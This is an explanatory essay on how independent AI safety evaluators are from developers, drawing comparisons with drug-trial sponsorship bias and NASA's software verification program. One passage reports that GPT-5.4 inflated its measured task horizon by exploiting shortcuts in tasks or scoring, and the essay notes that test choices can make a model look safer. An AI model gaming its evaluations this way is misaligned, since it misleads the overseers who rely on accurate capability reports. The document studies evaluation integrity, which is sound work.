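# Does organizational independence make AI safety evaluations more trustworthy?

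## What makes an AI safety evaluation independent

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model, or the safeguards around it, could cause serious harm. The companies that build and train models are called developers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, run these tests on their own products and increasingly let outside organizations run them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best available, so a model can lose that status without changing. The debate over independence is about how separate a model's testers should be from its developer.

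### One test, from question to result

A common question about a new model is whether it could break into a computer network without a person guiding it. To test this, an evaluator first has to turn the question into something measurable. Under the guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, the evaluator settles the purpose of the test, defines exactly which ability it should measure, writes down how to prompt the model and score its output, and then runs the test.

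A standard test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a target computer system. They give the model software tools and tell it to find the flag, and a program checks whether it did. Suppose the model captures 30 flags out of 50. The evaluators would report that score, compare it with those of human experts or older models on the same tasks, and give some judgment about what it means for real networks.

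An AI safety evaluation's score depends on choices made by the people who run it. One is how long to let the model try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites British government tests on simulated networks in which raising the limit from 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at 100 million. Another choice is which successes to count. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Such choices can affect a result even if nobody cheats,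 because a tester who hoped for a particular answer could stop checking once it appeared.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If a model crosses one, the developer has to add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. A bad result can therefore delay the developer and cost it money. Customers, insurers, investors and governments also rely on these results, but usually can't check them.

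### Who does the testing

In an in-house evaluation, the developer's own staff do the work. A developer can also choose and pay an outside firm to do it under contract. A third option is an evaluation by a body that the developer neither chooses nor pays, much as a restaurant does not choose its health inspector.

Much of the outside testing of frontier models doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. An evaluator may turn down the developer's money but still test at its invitation. A government institute has a public budget but may depend on the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the developer controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or commissions them.

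A reader learns little from the word "independent" on the cover of a report. Software engineers met this problem long ago and distinguished three kinds of independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written by a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software, defines them most fully. NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses the same scheme and credits it to the engineering body IEEE.

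**Technical independence** means that the evaluator forms its own view of the problem and uses its own methods and staff. The committee wanted checkers who had taken no part in building the system and who had their own tools. If they had to share a tool with the developer, they were to test it too, in case a flaw in it hid errors in the software. Even a fully separate team has little technical independence if it only reruns the developer's own test questions.

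**Managerial independence** means that the evaluator, not the developer, decides what to test, how and when to test it, and what to report. The committee added that checkers are most effective when they present their findings to the development team and its managers at the same time. The developers then have no chance to soften the findings before their managers hear them.

**Financial independence** means that the party under evaluation does not control the evaluator's budget. The committee worried that someone could divert the money before the evaluators finish or use it to pressure them.

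An evaluator can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. A developer might hire excellent outside evaluators and let them choose all their methods, but limit them to one risk and two weeks of work. An evaluator might have generous funding from a charity but no say over which models it can access.

### Six practical questions

Under these definitions, an AI evaluation's independence depends on who picks the evaluator, who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access, who controls publication, and where the evaluator's staff come from and go next.

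The developer that chooses an evaluator usually also pays it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out paying for a favorable finding, but Brundage and colleagues do not think it is enough, because an evaluator may still expect the next contract or invitation to depend on one. Rules for auditors in other fields often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients are a few frontier developers would struggle to stay below those thresholds.

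Scope matters because problems often appear outside the original brief. An evaluator that sets its own scope can investigate a surprising result. Under a narrow contract, the company can keep its promise to be tested while leaving the worrying behavior untested.

Access is harder to fix, since only the developer has the unreleased model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what good testing needs: a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and regular conversations with the engineers who know it best. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval. In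 the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them never got beyond partial independence. These teams often depended on foreign institutions for those resources, so independence requires more than freedom from the developer.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require assessors to get its written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says the reasons are confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are reasonable, but readers of the finished report can't easily tell whether the company used its approval for anything else.

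Staff members' ties to developers raise the most awkward question about independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. By Bak-Coleman's account, an evaluator considering a lucrative offer from the company under test could meet the standard. Yet few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them have worked for a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, calls a blanket ban on people with past ties impractical and undesirable, and relies on disclosing and managing conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let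 recent employees contribute in narrow technical roles where a long waiting period would exclude too many people. Disclosure lets readers see what pressures an evaluator is under, but does not remove those pressures.

### Accuracy and credibility

"Trustworthy" can mean accurate or credible. A report is accurate if it matches the facts, and credible if outsiders have good reason to believe it. The way an evaluation is organized can make its report accurate without making it credible, or the reverse.

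A team of academics with no ties to the developer and no money from it could test a model for three weeks, through the same kind of access ordinary customers have, and report that they found no evidence it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues use almost the same wording in a sample conclusion for the lightest grade of audit they propose, and warn that such an audit cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out. The academics' report would be truthful, but a patient attacker with better tools might still get a working attack out of the model.

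FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that tests AI models' mathematical ability rather than their safety, was not independent of OpenAI. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which the mathematicians who contributed did not know. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's role was disclosed only on the day it announced its o3 model's performance. The score may have been correct, but OpenAI was in a better position than anyone to know, and the late disclosure gave everyone else a reason to doubt it.

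People may still distrust an evaluator that is independent of developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded work on AI risk. Readers who distrust the movement will not be reassured that an evaluator takes nothing from the developer.

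Developers have begun to present deeper access as a way to make evaluations both independent and well informed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the goal as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. This leaves open whether people will still trust an evaluator that works so closely with a company.

### The case for outsiders and the case for insiders

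The AI Security Institute argues that outside testing can make evaluations both more credible and more accurate. It says outside testers often earn "legitimacy through their independence" and their freedom from conflicting interests, including when they choose which risks to examine. It also expects them to produce "a fuller capability profile" than developers may find on their own. It does not promise certification, because it considers the science too young for anyone to declare a system safe. That was an early assessment, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, still found many questions about the state of the science.

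Brundage and colleagues also argue from incentives. A developer's safety team works for a company that is racing to release products, and can be pressured to narrow its tests or sign off early. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts. As evidence that outsiders help, the paper cites safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that the outsiders were useful, but it doesn't establish that an in-house team with the same time and instructions would have missed the problems.

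The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes. Its main reason is that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". The Forum's members employ those teams, and the AI Security Institute does outside testing, so each is defending the kind of work it does.

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, illustrates the argument from knowledge. Before releasing the model, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Testing this required retraining the model at large scale, with equipment and skills that are rare outside the major AI companies. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, asked outsiders to criticize the methods, and revised the procedure in response to their comments.

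Insiders also tend to be quicker. The AI Security Institute expects its lightest round of automated tests to take one to two weeks, including the report, and its deepest to take several weeks, often close to a release date. The US Air Force similarly told the National Academies committee that software test findings take longer to reach the people who can act on them when the testers are further from daily development.

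The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Security Institute both want insiders and outsiders to test, and the Forum accepts that outsiders should bring their own methods. They disagree about managerial independence, or who controls the arrangement. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessments should go, based on what the developers judge most useful. The Institute treats the evaluator's own choice of risks as part of what makes its findings legitimate. A developer can pay for any amount of outside expertise without giving evaluators that control.

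## What happens to drug trials when the manufacturer pays

Pharmaceutical companies pay for most of the trials that test their drugs. Governments, charities and universities pay for others, often of the same drugs, so researchers can check whether the results differ. Drug research probably has more evidence than any other field on what happens when testers lack financial independence.

A drug trial is also harder to bias than most tests, because it has protections that any influence from the funder must overcome. Researchers randomly assign patients to groups, called arms. One arm takes the drug, and another takes a rival drug or a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know which treatment each patient is getting.

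### Seventy-five papers on who paid

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that collects and appraises medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

Most of the team's results are risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in another. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies found the same. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the two groups may not differ.

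| What Cochrane compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on efficacy (how well the product works) | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

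Sponsored studies had favorable efficacy results and favorable conclusions more often than other studies. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

The estimate for harms is the most relevant to safety testing, but it is inconclusive. It draws on only four papers, and its confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favorable findings in sponsored studies to almost three times as many. Manufacturers' trials may or may not play down side effects. There is better evidence that their products more often appear to work in these trials.

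Cochrane's team found that sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks that reviewers of medical evidence use: whether chance decided who got which treatment, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes they had planned to measure. The sponsored studies did better on blinding. The team concluded that an industry bias exists that the standard checks cannot explain.

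An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reached much the same conclusion. Thirteen of the studies it covered examined research methods, and none found that industry research was of poorer quality. Yet sponsored studies were more likely to favor the sponsor's product, with an odds ratio of 4.05. That looks far larger than Cochrane's risk ratio, partly because odds ratios above 1 are higher than the corresponding risk ratios when the outcome is common. If half of independent studies were favorable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 80% of sponsored ones were, a risk ratio of 1.6.

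In *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) explain that sponsored trials tend to have good methods because companies can afford contractors who supervise each hospital closely, and because they expect regulators to review the paperwork. An inspector with a checklist would therefore pass most sponsored trials, and would be correct on the items the checklist covers.

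Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 of the most cited clinical trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Companies funded 409 of them, wholly or in part, and 89% of those reached a conclusion that favored the sponsor's product. The share was 92% where industry was the only funder and 80% where it shared the cost. These figures are hard to interpret because trials of successful new drugs attract more citations than trials of drugs that fail.

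### The same two drugs under different funders

The Cochrane review states that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, but its data show only a correlation. A company that has studied a compound for years may have good reason to think it works before paying for a large trial, while academics and governments may fund trials of compounds that are less likely to work. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if every trial were fair.

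Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the effect of funding by using the fact that different funders often test the same drug against the same rival. If the drug does better when its own manufacturer pays, the quality of the drug can't be the reason.

Her opening example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. Three other trials of the same two drugs had different funders, and Effexor came out ahead in one. All 17 were double-blind randomized trials with the same standard outcomes. Three trials is too few to prove anything, and they differed in small ways, such as the country and whether patients were in hospital.

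Trials comparing paroxetine with a placebo illustrate the sponsorship effect, the amount by which a product looks better when its maker funds the test. When paroxetine's manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to the placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between those advantages, or 14 points.

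Oostrom repeated this across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 arms between them. In simplified form, her equation was:

*efficacy of a drug in a trial = baseline for that drug in that pairing + β × sponsorship + adjustments + error*

Sponsorship is 1 if the drug's own company paid for the trial, employed any of its authors, or had financial ties to them, and 0 if not. The adjustments cover the publication year and the psychiatric scale used. Because every drug has a separate baseline for each opponent, β measures only what changes when the company is involved.

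She estimated β, the effect of sponsorship, at 0.17 standard deviations. The average drug in her data beat the placebo, or the weakest drug in its trial, by 0.35 standard deviations, so the effect was 49% of the average advantage. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in its trial, on a base of 39%.

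The effect was larger when companies tested against each other. It was 83% of the average advantage in pairings where every trial had industry funding, and 39% where some trials had none. Wyeth wants Effexor to do better and Eli Lilly wants it to do worse, so their trials tend to favor opposite results, while a university has little reason to favor either. A tester who is independent of the manufacturer but works for its competitor is therefore not neutral.

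Economists randomly assigned auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but Oostrom could not randomly assign funders, so the trials might still differ in something besides who paid for them. Timing is the obvious candidate, because companies tend to test a drug early in its life, and a drug that had lucky results before approval will look worse in later trials, whoever pays. The estimate fell to 0.14 when she adjusted for the year relative to approval and to 0.10 when she gave large trials more weight, but both are still clearly above zero. For antipsychotics alone the estimate was 0.09, which could be chance, so most of the evidence comes from antidepressants.

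Her estimate also tended to be larger for drugs that went on to sell well. That fits the idea that larger potential profits lead to more bias, but inflated results could also have raised sales.

An effect of this size could determine whether a drug reaches patients. American regulators approved 23 of the 30 drugs in Oostrom's sample. She calculated that they would have approved about two fewer if each drug had looked less effective by the average sponsorship effect. She assumed that regulators took the reported results at face value.

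### How a funder can shape the evidence

A company can mislead doctors by funding several honest trials and publishing only the ones that come out well by luck. Oostrom found that this publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect she measured.

She had results from 77 unpublished trials. Arms testing the funder's own drug were about 15 percentage points more likely to be published if the drug did one standard deviation better. For other arms, including placebos and competitors' drugs in company-funded trials, the difference was 3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Most arms with poor results were still published, which suggests that journals were willing to accept them.

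When Oostrom added the unpublished trials in her data back in, counting each one once, the sponsorship effect fell by 20%. But her data had results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials on a public register between 2006 and 2010. If researchers had run four times as many trials as her sample contained, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished ones she could see, the effect would shrink by about 90%.

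The 90% figure comes from what Oostrom calls a back-of-the-envelope exercise, in which she had to count each known unpublished trial 19 times. Some of the missing trials may have been good ones that stalled for lack of patients.

Better evidence that companies withhold failures comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gets part of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A company that wants approval for a drug has to give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared those results with what appeared in journals. For 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2002, researchers had reported only 11% of the negative trials as negative. The rest were either unpublished or published with a positive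 spin.

A drug looks better when it is compared with a less effective treatment. Oostrom found that when a company sponsored a trial of its drug, the drug or placebo it was compared with was 0.13 standard deviations less effective, judging by its results in other trials. Her main estimate of 0.17 leaves this out because it only compares trials that used the same comparison treatment, so the total advantage of sponsorship could be larger.

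The same tendency appears outside psychiatry. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* reports a strong association, across 25 trials of a childhood epilepsy drug, between who funded a trial and what the drug was compared with. Lima and colleagues list placebos among the poor comparisons when an effective treatment already exists. A new drug can easily beat a placebo and still be worse than the one patients already take.

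Sometimes companies test a new drug against a placebo because the existing treatment is too expensive. Bastian, in *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias*, discusses tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart condition that costs over a quarter of a million dollars a year in the US. Its manufacturers have not been supplying it for trials of possible competitors, and German researchers estimated that buying it for one medium-sized trial would add €40 million a year. Some companies have instead run placebo trials in countries where patients can't get tafamidis. This leaves doctors without a direct comparison between the drugs, whether or not anyone intended that.

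**Unequal doses.** A sponsor can also choose an appropriate competing drug but give patients too low a dose of it. *Sponsorship, Antidepressant Dose, and Outcome in Major Depressive Disorder* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2012) examined 58 company-linked trials, which contained 60 comparisons between a sponsor's antidepressant and a competitor's. For each drug, the study calculated where the average dose fell within the recommended range. Relative to that range, the sponsor's drug had the higher dose in 22 comparisons and the competitor's in 3.

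In the trials that gave the sponsor's drug at a higher dose, patients taking it were also more likely to reach remission, meaning that their depression had largely lifted (odds ratio 1.28). In the other trials the odds ratio was 1.06, and that small advantage could be due to chance. On a looser measure of improvement, the two groups of trials differed much less, with odds ratios of 1.14 and 1.10.

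These results depend somewhat on which guidelines define the dose range. The count was 21 to 9 when regulators' ranges were used instead of those from psychiatric associations. Sinyor and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation. Doctors have settled on a dose for an old drug, while the best dose of a new one may still be uncertain, and researchers may allow themselves more room to raise it.

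Oostrom found no sign that dosing, or any other feature of trial design she could observe, explained the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and their patients were about equally ill. When she used these features to predict how well each drug should have done, the predicted advantage for sponsored arms was only about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

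That seems to conflict with Sinyor's result, though the two may partly differ because they measured dose differently. Oostrom used starting or minimum doses. Sinyor's team used the average dose at the end, and most of their trials let doctors adjust the dose. But Sinyor's team also saw the same tilt in the minimum and maximum doses that the trials allowed, so this can't be the whole explanation. Oostrom's estimate for design is also very imprecise. Its interval runs from minus 38% to 45% of the effect, so design could still matter a good deal.

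A table of average ages and doses can miss differences in how ill the patients were, as a case from her paper shows. In 1996 researchers without company funding pooled trials of St. John's wort, a herbal remedy, and concluded that it worked for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not claim it helped such people. Both conclusions could be correct for the patients studied.

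The last row of Cochrane's figures suggests that conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Many doctors read the summary and skip the tables, so a conclusion that is more favorable than the results can mislead them.

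When a trial fails to show that a new drug is better, its authors may write that the drug is just as good, which the trial was not designed to test. Or they may lead with a secondary measure that happened to improve. Lima and colleagues advise readers to rely on the methods and results and ignore the authors' interpretation. Peer reviewers can catch this kind of slant more easily than a missing trial, because the paper contains the evidence against it.

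Who has the right to publish may also matter. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 company-sponsored trials of antibody drugs. The funder kept the rights to the data and to publication in 71% of them. Of those trials, 81% favored the drug, compared with 63% of the others. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that managerial independence matters separately from who pays.

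### What reduced the bias

The main remedy for missing trials is pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record a study's plan and the outcomes it will measure before it begins. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals stopped accepting trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. A company could still withhold the results of a failed trial, but anyone could now see from the register that the trial had taken place. Registration also made it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome afterwards, because the original one was on record.

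Oostrom's sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005. In later trials it was lower by about 0.16, leaving only about 0.06. It was roughly zero among the registered trials in her sample, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 12% of the sample was registered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

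Other things changed besides the journals' rule. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report results, and people were becoming less tolerant of hiding data anyway. The effect declined gradually over these years, so Oostrom can't say how much of the improvement was due to registration.

Turner and colleagues also found an improvement when they repeated their comparison of FDA files and journals for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had run 30 trials of these drugs, 15 positive and 15 negative. Journals reported all the positive trials as positive. Of the negative trials, seven were published as negative, two were published as positive, and six were not published. The share of negative trials published as negative had risen from 11% in the earlier comparison to 47%.

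The published benefit of the older drugs had exceeded the benefit in the FDA's files by 0.10. For the newer drugs, this inflation fell to 0.05, with a published benefit of 0.29 and an FDA figure of 0.24. (Turner's units are based on differences between patients and Oostrom's on differences between trial arms, so 0.05 and 0.17 are not comparable.) A doctor who read only the journals would still have thought the newer drugs about a fifth more effective than they were. Four drugs is also a small sample for judging a whole industry.

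Enforcement has been poor. When Oostrom wrote, only about a quarter of registered trials reported results, estimated compliance with the 2007 law was below 50%, and regulators had never fined anyone for ignoring it. The rules also came too late for many drugs that people still take. Regulators approved Prozac in 1987 and Zoloft in 1991, and much of the published evidence on both predates registration.

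Companies now do well on the kinds of openness that journals require. Among the 600 most-cited trials, Siena and colleagues found a full protocol, the detailed plan of the study, for 92% of those funded only by industry and 72% of the others. But outsiders could get the raw data for only 1 of the 303 industry-only trials and 15 of the other 297. Independent researchers can therefore see what a company planned to do but can rarely redo the analysis.

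Disclosure is a milder remedy. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks researchers to name the funder and describe its role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Disclosure helps a trial's credibility more than its accuracy. Oostrom cites some evidence that physicians discount company-funded trials, but nobody had shown whether this changed what they prescribed. Readers who discount every company-funded trial will also undervalue the good ones.

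### Studies that find little or no effect

Several analyses have compared trials of similar treatments, as Oostrom did, and found much smaller differences linked to funding. Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues (2023), in *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, studied 164 trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths. They calculated a ratio in which 1 means industry-funded and other trials showed equal benefits, and a higher number means industry-funded trials showed larger ones. The ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.09.

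Industry had funded 88% of those trials, so the comparison group was small. Still, the interval rules out an effect nearly as large as the one Oostrom found. One plausible reason for the difference is that recording a death takes far less judgment than rating a psychiatric patient's mood. Another is that all 164 trials came from five leading medical journals, so the sample would miss any unfavorable trials that companies had left unpublished or placed elsewhere.

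Some null results come from studies too small to find much. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trials in hand surgery, reports a positive main outcome in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the ratio of the two rates is 1.26, almost exactly Cochrane's ratio for efficacy. The review is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of industry funding.

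*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative of the skeptical results. It combined eight earlier analyses covering 2,725 trials. Overall, commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 5%, but the uncertainty range included no exaggeration. In a comparison planned in advance, the researchers found no exaggeration in analyses that measured only whether a company had provided money, but 12% (interval 3% to 21%) in those that measured whether the company was in a position to influence the trial.

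If that split holds up, a company's control over a trial matters more than its money. A manufacturer that only funds a trial would do little harm, while one that also helps design the study and analyze the data would do more. The result is still uncertain, because Nejstgaard and colleagues asked for confirmation and the heart trials count against it. Bührer's team classed a trial as industry-funded only if a company had taken part in its design, conduct or analysis, not if it had merely donated the drug. That definition is close to a measure of control, and the team found no effect.

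A larger project may help settle this. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled a database of 4,936 trials. Their preliminary estimate, from about a fifth of the data, was that commercially funded trials exaggerated intervention effects by 10% (interval 4% to 16%). The funding source was missing for 35% of the trials.

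Whether a specific "funding bias" exists is still disputed. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that researchers should drop the idea. Cochrane defines a bias as a systematic error, and anyone who proposes a new one has to identify the mechanism and show that it distorts results. Roig-Loscertales thinks nobody has done either for industry money as such. Selective publication and poor comparison drugs are real problems, but they occur only in some trials, and reviewers can look for them directly.

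He is partly right. One proposal that Roig-Loscertales describes would apply a standard discount to every sponsored trial. If a company's trial found its drug three times as likely as a placebo to relieve pain, readers would divide by an average bias of 2.05 and treat the drug as 1.46 times as likely. Estimates of the bias range from almost nothing in heart disease to half of the benefit in psychiatry, so a single discount would be wrong in nearly every field. But his demand for a mechanism is easier to meet than he suggests. For antidepressants, researchers have compared the regulator's files with the journals and counted the trials missing from the journals.

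The field has also been slow to collect better evidence. Bastian points out that Cochrane has not updated its review since 2017 and that the review never defined sponsorship precisely. In 2022, other researchers published a search that found no adequate studies of whether large sums bias results more than small ones. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* would have reviewers judge each trial's conflicts separately and assess the quality of the information behind each judgment. That seems a better use of the evidence than applying one rule to all sponsored research.

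### From drugs to AI models

Publication bias carries over to AI most directly. Developers choose which of their own results to publish, and OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to get its approval before publishing theirs. Testing an AI model is also far cheaper than running a drug trial, which makes selective reporting easier. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, cites a study that put the median cost of a late-stage company-funded drug trial at $21.4 million. A company that doesn't publish such a trial has wasted a lot of money, and the patients know the trial took place. An AI developer could run an evaluation ten times with different settings and report only one, and outsiders would have no way of learning about the other nine.

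The limit on how long a model may work during a test is like the dose in a drug trial. A drug company benefits from giving its own product at a generous dose, but a developer testing its model for dangerous abilities benefits from a low limit, because a model that runs out of time looks safer. The British government's network tests showed how much a higher limit can raise scores. A developer could therefore get a lower score by setting a low limit and still report the result honestly.

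The choice of comparison matters in AI evaluations too. Evaluators often judge a new model against older ones, so a developer that wants to argue its model adds little risk can compare it with the most dangerous model already available. AI developers have less consistent interests than drug companies, though, because they want high scores on programming tests and low scores on hacking tests, and the skills overlap. The evidence from medicine is also mostly about exaggerated benefits. Cochrane had four papers on whether a manufacturer's tests understate harm, which is the question closest to AI safety, and could not answer it.

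AI evaluators usually know whose model they are testing. This hardly matters when a program scores the test, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. It matters more when people decide what counts, as METR's reviewers did when they rejected GPT-5.4's shortcuts, which roughly halved their estimate for the model. Reviewers could make such decisions without knowing which company built the model or whether a strict ruling would help or hurt it.

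Outsiders can repeat an AI safety evaluation much more easily than a drug trial. Repeating a drug trial requires new patients and millions of dollars, while someone who doubts a claim about a released model can often rerun the evaluation within weeks, so a false claim should come to light sooner. Repetition helps less before release, when only the developer can grant access, or when the claim concerns a version without safeguards, which is never released to the public.

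Evaluators could also borrow pre-registration. Before receiving a model, they could record which tests they will run, how long the model will have to complete them, and what score would count as dangerous. They might have to file some details privately to avoid publishing instructions for misuse or letting developers train on the questions. Getting developers to take part would be harder. Drug companies registered their trials because journals they needed would otherwise have refused to publish the results. AI developers publish on their own websites, so someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, would have to require pre-registration.

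## NASA's separate organization for checking software

Since 1988 NASA has paid outsiders to check its most important spacecraft software. Engineers call this independent verification and validation, or IV&V. Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what the mission needs. NASA wanted its checkers to have technical, managerial and financial independence. Many drug trials lack financial independence, so NASA's experience shows what a fuller separation can achieve and how hard it is to maintain.

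### How the program began

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for an outside audit of how NASA assessed risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also objected to NASA managers' suggestions that the agency could cut back its expensive software tests. He argued that even small changes to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

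The audit panel reported in 1988 that IBM, which produced the Shuttle's software, was also doing the supposedly independent checks, with some help from NASA's Johnson Space Center. The panel recommended giving the job to people outside the Shuttle program. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a congressional committee made a similar recommendation in March 1988, and in May NASA expanded a contract with Intermetrics to do the work.

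Within four years the Shuttle program office was planning to end the contract. It had already cut the team from 40 people to 24. The smaller team cost $3.2 million a year, while the flight software as a whole cost well over $100 million. Managers believed the internal checks were now good enough. They asked the Council for a review, and it appointed the committee that also defined the three kinds of independence.

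The committee opposed the cut. Since 1988 the outside checkers had written or prompted 37 error reports, and 12 of these described errors that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. The internal checks had missed all of them. Four of the 12 involved the connection between the primary software IBM wrote and the backup software Rockwell wrote. One of those four could have shut down all the main engines.

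This is the best direct evidence for NASA's approach, but the severity ratings did not reflect how likely each error was to cause trouble. The checkers were also extra people with their own specialized tools, so some of the benefit may have come from additional effort rather than independence. But IBM already had 153 people on the Shuttle software, with an average of 13 years' experience. The checkers' job was to look across the whole system, while each developer had reason to concentrate on its own part.

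The independent checkers didn't catch everything. In May 1992 a software fault nearly forced the crew of the shuttle Endeavour to abandon a satellite rescue. Programmers had introduced the error in an update the year before, while Intermetrics was under contract.

NASA kept IV&V. In 1991, Congress passed a spending law that required the agency to provide $10 million for an IV&V facility at West Virginia University, according to *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General. Builders finished the facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1994. By 2014 the program had 273 workers, 224 of them contractors.

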